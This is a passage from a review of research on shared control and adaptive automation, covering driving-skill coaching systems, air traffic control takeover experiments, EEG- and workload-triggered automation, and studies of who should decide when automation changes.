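To pick the control, the system measures how much closer each segment gets to an expert's driving when help is on. It multiplies each improvement by the relevance of the skill to that segment, then adds up the results. Here is an invented example with three segments:

| Segment | Improvement with help | Steering relevance | Throttle relevance | Braking relevance |
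|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long straight | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Approach to a tight turn | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The turn itself | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total for the skill** | | **7.0** | **10.6** | **2.4** |

Throttle control has the highest total, so this driver would work the gas pedal without help while the system helped with steering and braking. Braking might be the driver's worst skill, but the method leaves it for later if even strong help barely improves it.

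A professional racing coach gave similar advice. The researchers showed the coach videos of 20 participants, half of whom had driven with an α of 0.8 in the second stage and half with an α of 0.05. For the group with strong help, the system's choices matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. They matched less often for the group with weak help, and less often still when the calculation ignored how people drove with help. But the groups were small, and the coach put braking first for only two of the 20 participants, so in most cases the system only had to choose between steering and throttle.

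The other 30 participants took part in the coaching experiment. All of them had strong help in the second stage, and then either practiced alone or received coaching. The table shows how much their driving changed between the first two laps and the final three, with the uncertainty interval in brackets.

| Measure | Self-practice | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 s (−23.8 to 2.6) | −29 s (−38.7 to −19.5) |
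| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 (−21.2 to 14.4) | −33.5 (−49.1 to −17.9) |
| Jerk (lower is smoother) | +2.1 (−3.5 to 7.9) | −6.6 (−12.2 to −1.0) |
| Laps completed within three minutes | +7 points (−20 to 33) | +28 points (6 to 49) |
| Distance from the expert's path | −1.1 (−2.5 to 0.3) | −5.4 (−13.5 to 2.7) |

The groups differed significantly on the first three measures. An extra gain of 18 seconds is large for a lap with a three-minute limit, especially after only five minutes of practice. However, the lap-time figure includes only completed laps, so the weakest drivers may contribute little to it.

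It is harder to tell which part of the coaching worked, because coached drivers operated one control alone, had help with the other two, and got verbal advice on what to practice. The self-practice group might have improved if given only the advice. A yoked comparison group, in which each driver practiced the control the system had chosen for someone else, would show whether the choice mattered. If those drivers improved as much as the coached drivers, practicing any one control with help on the others would be enough.

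Having one control to oneself plausibly mattered. The driver's foot fully determines the throttle, so the driver can learn what the pedal does without working out how much of the result came from the system. The driver also practices the pedal as part of a whole lap, which avoids the main drawback of practicing parts separately, that people tend to be worse at combining them.

Participants rated this kind of help as significantly more challenging than the strong help in the second stage, but about equally helpful. One participant struggled with the steering during practice and felt no better at it, but noticed an improvement in the test laps. Learners' impressions during practice may therefore poorly predict which kind of help teaches them most.

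### Proximal State Nudging

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) follows up on Z-COACH, which chooses which control to practice, with a method that chooses which situations to practice in. It starts from the observation that a driver may handle a bend well from the usual line but struggle after drifting wide. Such a driver would learn more from starting the bend slightly wide than from another lap on the usual line.

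The method gives each situation, or state, a learnability score φ (phi):

φ = expected reward with help − expected reward without help, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

A state includes the car's position, direction and speed. If a driver does equally well with and without help, φ is low. This is supposed to happen when the situation is either too easy or too hard.

The system then compares possible paths over the next few moments and gives each one a planning score:

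score = w₁ × average φ along the path + w₂ × task reward

Both weights were 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the usual line through a bend has an average φ of 0.3 and a reward of 0.9, so its score is 0.6. A wider line has an average φ of 0.8 and a reward of 0.6, so its score is 0.7. The system therefore nudges the driver toward the wider line, trading a somewhat worse bend now for more expected learning. The reward term is meant to rule out lines that would end in a crash.

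The method also reduces the help where φ is high:

α′ = α × (1 − φ)

When α is 0.8 and φ is 0.75, α′ is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The weight of the driver's commands rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the driver sees their effects much more clearly.

### Does a large benefit from help mean a person can learn?

The method depends on φ being low when a situation is too hard, and that is not guaranteed. In the simple formula from the measurement studies, performance equals 1 − D × (1 − α) × (1 − skill). The difference between assisted and unassisted performance is then D × α × (1 − skill), which is largest for the hardest tasks and the least skilled operators. If φ were equal to this difference, with D at 1 and α at 0.8, the rule would give the following help:

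| Skill | φ | α′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

Weaker operators would get less help than stronger ones, which is the opposite of assist-as-needed. φ falls at high difficulty only if the help stops working there. A capable system could take a bend at a speed that no beginner could learn to handle in an afternoon, and the bend would still get a high φ.

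On a real road, the states where help makes the most difference include those where it prevents a crash, so a designer would need a separate safety limit on how far α can fall.

The method did work well with simulated learners. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues trained neural networks to land a spacecraft in a simple video game, and recalculated φ every 30 attempts as the learners improved. After 300 attempts, the learners trained with Proximal State Nudging landed more successfully on their own than those trained with Stochastic Q Bumpers, with two other kinds of shared control, or without help. They also crashed much less during training than learners without help. The researchers used an α of 0.1 because higher values did not improve assisted performance and made the learners worse on their own.

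### Two driving studies

The researchers then tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty drove laps of the same race track as in the Z-COACH study, and the other 30 practiced parallel parking in a 13-meter gap. For each task, ten people practiced with Proximal State Nudging, ten with plain blending at an α of 0.8, and ten alone. All 60 drove without help before and after practice.

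| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Two laps | Four attempts |
| Unassisted improvement, compared with plain blending | Larger on all three measures, but significantly so only for lap time (about 5 times) | Larger for time and collisions, with strong effects mainly from an unfamiliar starting angle (over 7 times) |
| Unassisted improvement, compared with self-practice | Significantly larger for smoothness and closeness to an expert's path, but significantly smaller for lap time | Larger for time and collisions, again mainly from an unfamiliar angle |
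| Collisions during practice | Less than half as many as in self-practice, and similarly few with plain blending | Less than 60% as many as in self-practice, but fewer still with plain blending |

The paper's headline result is "up to 7x larger gains in unassisted skill" than with blending. That figure comes from parking at an angle people had not practiced, and the effect was much weaker at the angle they had practiced. Skill in unfamiliar situations is still valuable, and arguably matters most when automation fails.

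A ratio of improvements can also exaggerate a difference. If one group gets 7 seconds faster and another gets 1 second faster, the ratio is 7. If the second group instead gets half a second faster, the ratio doubles to 14, although the gap between the groups has grown by just half a second. With ten people in each group, chance could easily cause a change of that size.

Plain blending with α fixed at 0.8 is also a weak baseline, because it gives strong help on every attempt, which is close to the condition in which the guidance hypothesis predicts poor learning. The researchers did not test people with a lower constant α, or with an α that simply decreased from lap to lap.

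Self-practice is the harder baseline to beat, and on the race track it improved lap times more than Proximal State Nudging did. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that people who practiced alone may have focused on speed and driven less smoothly as a result. That may be true, but the instructions were to finish the lap as quickly as possible, so the self-practice group improved more at the assigned task. In racing, Proximal State Nudging therefore led to better technique and fewer crashes during practice than self-practice did, but a smaller gain in speed.

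Z-COACH, by contrast, improved lap times more than self-practice did on the same track. This may be because its drivers had full control of one input, while drivers in the newer study probably had to share all of them. The guidance hypothesis would predict this difference. However, the practice periods also differed, and only Z-COACH gave advice about which skill to work on.

### How much of the method the human studies tested

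The driving studies seem to have used a simpler version of the method than the one in the equations. The paper gives only one value of α for them, 0.8, and mentions reducing α only in its description of the algorithm. The results are therefore probably evidence about guiding people toward useful situations, not about the formula α′ = α(1 − φ).

φ did not change as people learned, either. The researchers estimated it beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed for the hour-long session. For racing, they used a linear regression based on 50 demonstrations, with and without help. A plain linear model can only rise or fall steadily with speed, so it cannot represent a zone in which medium speeds teach more than both low and high ones. The estimate did at least depend on how each person was driving. On the tight turn near the end of the track, the system would nudge a slower driver to go wide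 and a faster one to concentrate on the exit.

The parking version was less personalized. The system chose among eight places to start backing in, based only on φ, which was highest directly in front of the space. It probably guided most people to about the same place. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from showing everyone a good starting point, which is more like the demonstration that Li and colleagues studied in 2006 than personalized help. Participants' written comments are consistent with this. People who had practiced alone mainly mentioned getting used to the steering wheel, while those who had practiced with the system more often mentioned new strategies, such as where to turn the wheel. A strategy is also more likely than a feel for the wheel to carry over to a new starting angle.

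The paper presents the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but both studies measured how novices learn. All the tests took place within the same session, and Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues list longer studies of retention as future work. To find out whether the method prevents deskilling, researchers would have to recruit skilled drivers, have them use the system for months, and compare their unassisted driving before and after with that of similar drivers who used plain blending.

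## Simulator experiments that move work between operator and automation

The driving studies tested novices within an hour or so of their first practice, but many operators of automated systems finished their training long ago. These operators have several tasks to do at once, and automation can take over whole tasks, such as identifying targets or keeping aircraft apart. Researchers have simulated this kind of work to find out what happens when the automation fails, and whether it helps to move tasks between the operator and the automation during a mission.

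### When fixed automation fails

Fixed automation does the same share of the work whatever state the operator is in. Its degree depends on how much the system does and on how far its work extends, from collecting information, through analyzing it and recommending a decision, to carrying out the action. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of experiments on fixed automation. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but operators knew less about the situation and performed worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees, the harder they fall".

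Griffiths and colleagues tested takeovers with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off on the way out, and looked for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close. For half the participants, the automation highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant had to judge which pairs would conflict and intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. There were 30 conflicts in 90 minutes, and the automation missed the same six in both groups without warning.

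Participants with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it had missed (d = 0.46, or about half a standard deviation). An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the 5 nautical miles that should separate it from other aircraft. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. Participants with more automation also trusted it more, even though it failed equally often for both groups. The benefits of more automation were less clear, because workload only tended to be lower (p = 0.08) and the researchers did not measure how well participants handled routine conflicts.

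The delay is probably an out-of-the-loop problem rather than deskilling, because everyone had spent half an hour controlling the traffic manually earlier the same day. However, the group with less automation kept resolving conflicts by hand throughout the session, so its members had both more recent practice and more reason to follow the traffic. The experiment cannot separate these two advantages.

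Every three minutes, the simulation paused and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When participants rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. For example, an operator who usually resolved 75% of such conflicts would resolve about 63%. One extra point of fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, while one extra point of trust raised them by a factor of 1.36.

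Ratings like these could in principle warn a system that the operator is in a poor state to take over. But in an earlier experiment, published in 2022, Griffiths and colleagues found that workload had no effect and that people whose trust had risen took over more slowly. A designer would therefore treat rising trust as a danger sign based on the 2022 results but as reassuring based on the 2025 results.

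### Handing a task back

If operators lose track because they have too little to do, occasionally giving them back some of the work might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine instruments. They also had to notice when that automation failed. Each participant completed three 30-minute sessions, and all groups noticed few of the failures in the first 40 minutes.

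In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes regardless of how well they had been monitoring. Others took it over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. A control group left the task to the automation throughout. After the automation resumed the task, participants under both rules detected significantly more of its failures.

Since a fixed schedule also worked, the benefit did not depend on choosing the right person or the right moment. Detection was so poor in every group that most people probably got the task back under the performance rule. The result fits Bainbridge's proposal that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. However, Bainbridge wanted to preserve their skill at controlling the process, while this experiment measured how well people monitored a machine.

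In a related 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, a temporary return to manual control reduced missed failures for both pilots and non-pilots. The benefit lasted longer when the manual periods were repeated (described in Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001, *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*).

### Taking a task away

Thirteen years later, Parasuraman tested a rule that responded to poor detection in the opposite way. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults ran five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They had to identify 20 targets from a drone's camera, with six seconds for each, and decide what to do whenever a ground vehicle stopped. They also answered radio calls and monitored a map. Eight times per mission, an icon on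 the map moved, and participants had to press a key if they noticed.

If a participant had noticed fewer than two of four icon changes by the middle of the mission, software took over target identification for the rest of the mission. The researchers compared missions run under this rule with missions in which the software always took over at the halfway point and missions in which it never did. Every participant flew four missions of each kind.

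| Measure | Never automated | Always automated halfway | Automated after poor detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly helped. The adaptive rule also seems better than the fixed one, with 35% more changes noticed and a lower workload, though the difference in answers to the questions was not significant. (The paper puts the gain in changes noticed at 54% in one place and 34% in another, but the percentages it reports give 35%.)

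This advantage is hard to explain because the two conditions were almost identical. In 60 of 64 missions, the adaptive rule turned the software on at the same moment as the fixed rule. In the other four, participants had noticed enough changes to go without help. Even if they had then noticed every change in the second half, instead of the 42.9% typical of the fixed rule, the overall average would have risen by less than 4 points, and the actual gap was 15 points. The statistical results were also the same when the researchers left out the participants who went without help. Most of the gap must therefore have some cause other than better-targeted help.

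Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that the adaptive rule evened out differences between people. In the first round of easier missions, 13 participants got help and three did not. The three had noticed more changes in the first half, but the two groups performed about equally in the second. Chance alone would produce some of this convergence. With only four changes to notice, spotting one more by luck adds 25 points, so people with high scores in the first half will tend to score closer to average in the second.

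### Why poor performance is an ambiguous trigger

After poor detection, the 1996 rule increased the operator's work and the 2009 rule reduced it. Both responses can be right, because an overloaded operator has no time to look and one with too little to do may stop looking.

Each of the two experiments made one of these explanations more likely. In the 2009 missions, participants handled a steady stream of targets, calls and vehicle stops, so help with the targets gave them time to look at the map. In the 1996 experiment, participants had left the engine task to the automation for 40 minutes. They had other work but did not need to deal with the engine instruments until something went wrong. A designer who knows that a mission will be uniformly busy or uniformly quiet can choose the response in advance, but real shifts often include both busy and quiet periods.

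The wrong response can make the problem worse. Suppose an inattentive controller misses two conflicts and the system automates more of the work. The controller then has less reason to follow the traffic and misses more conflicts, so the system automates still more. In the reverse error, the system gives an overloaded operator another task, the operator makes more mistakes, and the system adds more tasks. In both cases, each adjustment moves the operator further from the target, however well the designer has chosen the speed of adjustment.

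A measure of workload alongside performance would help to tell these cases apart:

| Performance | Workload | Likely problem | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | High | Overload | More automation, or an easier task |
| Poor | Low | Inattention | Return some work to the operator |
| Good | High | Little spare capacity | Help before performance drops |
| Good | Low | Perhaps none yet, but attention may drift | Occasional periods of manual control |

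Even this table leaves out operators who perform poorly because they lack the skill. They may need help now and practice later.

Another drawback of performance triggers is that they respond only after something has gone wrong. In a highly automated job, the operator may also do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure. Partly for these reasons, researchers are interested in signals from the brain, eyes and body, which a system can record continuously without interrupting the work.

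### Testing a brain signal against a yoked control group

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Beta waves tend to be stronger when a person is alert, and the slower alpha and theta waves when a person is drowsy. In earlier work, researchers at NASA had calculated an index of engagement by dividing the strength of the beta waves by the combined strength of the alpha and theta waves. Their system automated a task when the operator's engagement rose and handed it back when engagement fell.

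Comparing an adaptive system with one that never changes may not show whether responding to the operator's state helps, because switching can affect performance even when it has nothing to do with that state. Prinzel and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which six pilots did a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control. The pilots tracked better when control switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60. An adaptive system could outperform a fixed one just because it switches more often, or because it automates the task for more of the session.

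Prinzel and colleagues randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. All three did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control while they also listened for occasional unusual tones. In the adaptive group, each person's EEG controlled the switching. Each member of the yoked control group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the adaptive group, regardless of their own EEG. The third group got random sequences that resembled those of the adaptive group.

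The adaptive group had significantly smaller tracking errors and reported significantly less workload than either of the other groups. The tones also produced larger brain responses in the adaptive group, which is consistent with the workload ratings because these responses tend to shrink as workload rises. Each adaptive participant and their yoked partner had the same total amount of automation and the same number of switches, so the timing of the switches most likely explains the difference between them.

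This is the strongest design among the adaptive experiments, but it doesn't prove that EEG-based switching is better than no switching. A yoked operator may get the task back at a moment of high workload, when the EEG rule would have given it to the automation, so some of the adaptive group's advantage could come from badly timed switches that harmed the other groups. Someone choosing a system would also want a comparison with constant automation and with a sensible fixed schedule, like the ten minutes of manual control in the 1996 experiment.

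### Adding and removing drones

A brain signal can also control task difficulty. In *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload* (Afergan, Peck and colleagues, 2014), 12 people guided between three and seven simulated drones to targets while avoiding no-fly zones that occasionally moved. The system removed a drone when it detected high workload and added one when it detected low workload. The operator got no extra help with the remaining drones. To make the changes plausible, the researchers told participants that they belonged to a team whose members passed drones to each other.

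The system estimated workload by shining near-infrared light through the forehead and measuring blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The researchers first recorded each person doing an easy and a hard memory task. They trained a program to tell these recordings apart, then used it during the drone task.

Several precautions limited the effect of errors in this estimate. The system acted only when its average confidence over eight seconds was above 80%, and it waited at least 20 seconds between changes. It also removed only drones with a clear path ahead, because an operator might be working on one heading for a no-fly zone.

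Each person spent ten minutes with this system and ten minutes in which drones came and went at random intervals of 20 to 40 seconds. The researchers chose these intervals to produce about as many changes as the adaptive system made.

| Measure (average per person) | Random changes | Changes based on the brain signal |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that entered a no-fly zone on the way to a target | 5.00 | 3.25 |
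| No-fly zones entered | 7.42 | 4.75 |
| Distance flown inside no-fly zones (pixels) | 206 | 101 |
| Drones waiting for attention at any moment | 1.37 | 1.14 |
| Drones under control at any moment | 4.69 | 4.41 |

The number of drones that entered a no-fly zone fell by 35%, while about as many as before reached their targets without entering one. The first four differences in the table were significant. The adaptive condition also had about 6% fewer drones under control. This difference was not significant, but it could explain a little of the improvement, or more if mistakes increase sharply once an operator has too many drones. A yoked sequence would have kept the number of drones the same.

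As in the NASA experiment, the random changes may have caused some errors by adding a drone when the operator was already struggling. Operators with a constant four or five drones might have done as well as the adaptive group, but the researchers did not test this.

Afergan and colleagues mention an earlier system, from 2007, that also made a drone task easier. Wilson and Russell monitored the engagement of a person in charge of a single drone, and had success with slowing the drone down or presenting alerts. Slowing the drone gives the operator more time for each decision without requiring anyone else to take over part of the job. In a real control room, a drone removed from one operator's screen has to go to a colleague, who may be just as busy.

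### Two systems for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers can have too much to do now, and may have too little as automation takes over more of their job. Two experiments used EEG to address these problems.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a system designed to address overload on 12 students finishing three years of training as controllers. Each student managed two 15-minute traffic scenarios, which began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. A computer was first trained on the student's EEG from short samples of easy and hard traffic, then estimated workload during the scenarios from the most recent 30 seconds of EEG.

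In one scenario, the system changed the student's radar display when estimated workload was high. It hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector, suppressed all but critical alerts, made collision warnings more noticeable and highlighted any aircraft calling on the radio. The student's controlling tasks stayed the same. In the other scenario, the display did not change.

The system came on more often in the hard period than in the easy one (p = 0.04), as intended. Students also responded faster in the scenario with the adaptive display (p = 0.045), and their EEG showed lower workload in its hard period (p = 0.04). Their own workload ratings were also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068).

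These benefits may have had little to do with better timing. A display that hides irrelevant aircraft and shows who is calling might help a controller all the time. The researchers suspected that constant help could make the job too easy, but they did not test a condition in which the special display stayed on throughout, or a yoked condition in which it came on at times unrelated to the student's workload. Either condition would have shown whether the EEG was necessary.

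To counter inattention, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) reduced the automation when the EEG suggested low vigilance, in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers, with an average age of 45, supervised simulated traffic based on Munich airport in a future scenario where software issued most of the instructions and resolved conflicts.

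Every five minutes, the system checked the controller's vigilance score. If vigilance had mostly been low, the controller had to do more by hand, including accepting aircraft and dealing with predicted conflicts. The system also enlarged the sector, highlighted aircraft the controller had not looked at, and displayed questions about the traffic. It restored high automation once vigilance had recovered. Each controller did one 45-minute scenario with this system and another with constant high automation.

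| Measure | Constant high automation | Automation based on vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score, from about 0 (low) to 1 (high) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time with low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Drop in vigilance from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 38 | 43 (not significantly different) |

The differences in average vigilance and in time with low vigilance were significant. The researchers did not run a statistical test on the drop over time.

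However, the vigilance score was both the trigger and the main result, so an error in the score would affect both. The researchers calibrated it by recording each controller for 15 minutes and treating the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. Controllers also answered two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes. The computer may therefore have partly learned to recognize the brain activity of answering questions, and the low-automation mode presented similar questions. A controller's score could then rise even if they watched the traffic no better.

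Eye tracking provides some independent support, since controllers looked at new aircraft significantly sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045). But Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure how well the controllers did their job, because the software did nearly all of it when automation was high. The experiment is reasonable evidence that periods of manual work keep controllers more engaged, but it does not show that they would take over better after a failure.

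The researchers note that they did not test random switching, which they expect would also have reduced the loss of vigilance, though less effectively. The 1996 experiment gives some reason to think a simple schedule might be enough. Checking only every five minutes is also slow, since a controller whose attention drifts just after a check could spend nearly five minutes in that state before the system responds.

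### Steering help that responds to gaze and force

The driving experiment by Luo, Weng and colleagues (2020), *A Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Scheme for Semi-Autonomous Driving*, used workload to adjust a continuous force instead of moving whole tasks. Participants steered a simulated military vehicle at 15 miles per hour while looking for threats in a series of images on another screen. The system applied its own force to the steering wheel:

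total steering force = driver's force + β × system's force

Here β (beta, unrelated to beta waves) sets the strength of the help. Unlike α in the blending rule, it does not reduce the weight of the driver's input, and it can be greater than 1.

The rule for β used three measurements:

- **Workload.** The system estimated workload from the last four seconds of eye movements, and generally helped more when workload was high.
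- **Force on the wheel.** With a light force, the main part of β was close to 1, in case the driver had moved the wheel by accident. At moderate workload, it fell toward 0.1 as the driver pushed harder, which handed over most of the control. It stayed near 1 if the driver was overloaded.
- **Eyes on the road.** If the driver was looking only at the surveillance images, the system added 0.4 to β at moderate workload and 0.9 at high workload.

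β would therefore be about 0.1 for an attentive driver who pushed hard at moderate workload and about 1.9 for an overloaded driver who never looked at the road.

Of the 24 usable participants, only 12 took part in the comparison of this system with a fixed β of 1. The other 12 provided the eye-movement data for the workload estimate. In the comparison, a new set of images appeared every 1.5 seconds in one half of each drive and every 6.5 seconds in the other.

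| Measure | Fast images, fixed help | Fast images, adaptive help | Slow images, fixed help | Slow images, adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the center line | 0.36 m | 0.28 m | 0.26 m | 0.21 m |
| Driver's average steering force (newton-meters) | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Workload rating | 14.1 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

With adaptive help, drivers stayed significantly closer to the center of the lane, used less than half as much force and trusted the system more. They also reported a slightly but significantly lower workload (p = 0.044). The kind of help did not significantly affect how accurately drivers spotted threats.

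The workload estimate may have contributed little to these results. When tested on people whose data had not been used to train it, it distinguished high from moderate workload only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The adaptive system's response to the driver's force is a more likely cause. To imitate a sensor error, the simulator's automation steered toward a line one meter to the side of the true center. With fixed help, a driver had to keep pushing against the system to stay in the center. The adaptive system often gave way, which would explain both the smaller force and the better position in the lane. A version that responded to force alone might have done just as well, and the advantage might shrink if the automation followed the right line.

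Luo and colleagues designed the rule to give as much help at very low workload as at very high workload, whereas the system of Di Flumeri and colleagues reduced automation when vigilance was low. More help may keep a bored driver on the road for the next few seconds, but it also leaves the driver with even less to do. The driving experiment could not test the rule at very low workload, because its workload estimate had only two possible values, moderate and high.

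### Whether anyone tested unassisted skill afterwards

None of these adaptive experiments measured whether the adjustments preserved or improved the operator's ability to do the whole job alone. The 2009 reconnaissance study included missions without automation, but these were for comparison and were mixed in varying order with the others. Aricò and colleagues tested students with and without the adaptive display, but gave no final test of what they had learned or lost. The drone, vigilance and steering experiments compared conditions only while people were using them, and the NASA experiment's results concern tracking, workload and brain responses during the session.

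The 1996 experiment came closest, because the benefit of ten minutes of manual control lasted after the automation resumed. But the benefit was in noticing the automation's failures, and a person can notice that an engine system has failed without being able to run it by hand.

These experiments could hardly have shown deskilling. Each mission, drive or traffic scenario lasted between about three and 45 minutes, and deskilling would take far longer. Most participants were also students or other young adults with only brief training on the task, so they had little established skill to lose.

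Like Proximal State Nudging, adaptive automation needs to be tested with experienced operators who use the system for months. A yoked group, which would do the same amount of manual work as the adaptive group but at times unrelated to their own state, would show whether timing matters. If both groups kept their skill equally well, the amount of practice would matter more than its timing, and a manager could preserve skill with a timetable instead of an EEG cap.

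## Experiments on who should decide, and on the cost of each change

When the help changes on a timetable or in response to EEG readings, the operator does not decide when it changes. In adaptable automation, the operator makes that decision. In a third arrangement, either the system or the operator proposes a change and the other approves it. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) explains that roboticists call an arrangement "mixed-initiative" if both the person and the machine can change the level of autonomy.

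### The case for each arrangement

The best reason to let the system act without being asked is that a busy operator may be unable to ask for help. A drone operator with four urgent alerts would have to notice that they were falling behind, choose a task to hand over and press a button, all of which would take attention away from the alerts. Many people also don't ask when they could. Earlier studies by Lee and Moray and by Riley found that operators strongly preferred manual control even when they could automate a task.

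An operator knows things that no sensor measures, such as when a busy spell is about to end. Changes the operator makes don't surprise them or depend on an accurate estimate of their workload. But choosing takes effort, a trade-off that *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) also describes for software interfaces. Gloria Calhoun argued for operator control in 2022 and found that publications on adaptive automation outnumbered those on adaptable automation by ten to one.

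If the system proposes changes for the operator to approve, the operator doesn't have to watch for signs of overload but can still refuse a bad change. Approval takes time, so this arrangement may suit a drone operator who has a minute to give up a task, but not a driver who is heading for a ditch.

### A brain signal against a key press

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran two experiments with the same set of cockpit-like tasks. Participants kept a circle on a target with a joystick, managed fuel levels, and watched for failures in an automated monitoring system. They also tried to remember the readings on the surrounding instruments. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control.

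In one experiment, an EEG index of engagement controlled the switching. In the other, participants pressed the spacebar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. Each experiment had a yoked control group, and its analysis covered 36 people over three 15-minute trials.

| Measure | EEG switching | Yoked to EEG group | Key press | Yoked to key-press group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
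| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Monitoring failures noticed | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

The EEG group did not differ significantly from its yoked group on any of these measures. The only hint of a benefit was among people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation. Of these people, those with EEG switching recalled more instrument readings than those in the yoked group, but the experiment tested many such combinations, so this could be a chance result. In the 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, the EEG group tracked better and reported less workload than its yoked group, so the evidence for EEG switching is mixed.

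In the key-press experiment, the people who could choose had 43% more fuel error than their yoked partners (p = 0.002) and reported a higher workload (p = 0.016). Both groups got the same automation at the same times, so the work of choosing probably caused the difference. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the people who could choose had the extra task of monitoring their own performance.

The design of the key probably added to this burden. Most people automated the joystick task only about 7% of the time, which still took about 19 key presses over the 45 minutes. The few who automated it 40% of the time had to press the key about 108 times. A switch that stayed on until the operator turned it off would have required much less attention.

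People who pressed the key more often tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues think choosing distracted them, but people who were struggling also had more reason to press the key.

The only significant difference between the EEG group and the key-press group was that workload was 20% lower with EEG. This comparison is weaker than those with the yoked groups, because the two groups came from separate experiments. The EEG system may also have automated the joystick task for much more than 7% of the time, which would have lowered workload regardless of who decided.

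Choosing takes less effort when people rarely need to do it. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm. For six, the robot slowed down automatically as they came closer. Another 11 could choose among three speeds, and ten had a robot with a fixed medium speed. The people who could choose changed the speed about once on average. They rated the task as more demanding than the fixed-speed group did, but their average rating fell from 3.1 in the first assembly to 1.7 in the fourth.

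Assembly took 320 seconds with the automatic robot, 381 seconds when people set the speed, and 446 seconds in the fixed-speed group. This is weak evidence about who should decide, because the fixed robot could never exceed 65% of full speed. People also had some control over the automatic robot, since they could slow it by moving closer. This may be why they felt about as much autonomy as those who set the speed with buttons.

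### When people set their own help

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people adjust the assistance they received between tasks, so they did not have to do it while steering. The 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, used a joystick to guide a robot arm toward household objects. As in some of the blending systems described earlier, α rose with the system's confidence in its guess about the user's target.

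Participants first tried the arm without help and at three preset levels of help. They then asked for "more" or "a little less", and a researcher adjusted the maximum α and the levels of confidence at which help began and peaked. If someone asked for more and then immediately for less, the next adjustment was half as large, which kept the setting from swinging back and forth. Everyone reached a setting they were happy with, in ten minutes on average.

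Some people accepted slower performance to keep more control. In seven of the 34 rounds of tuning, the chosen setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 rounds it required more switches between the joystick's control modes than maximum help did. These counts are weak evidence, because each average came from about three attempts. Even if both settings were equally fast, chance could make the chosen setting appear that much slower in about seven rounds.

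The changes between the first and second tasks are more convincing. Uninjured participants reduced the help they received (p = 0.006) and performed worse, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020) and performed better. The order of the tasks varied, so a harder second task is unlikely to explain these changes. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people care about more than speed and effort. However, an uninjured volunteer loses little by taking longer to reach a mug, so their choices may not predict those of someone who depends on the arm every day.

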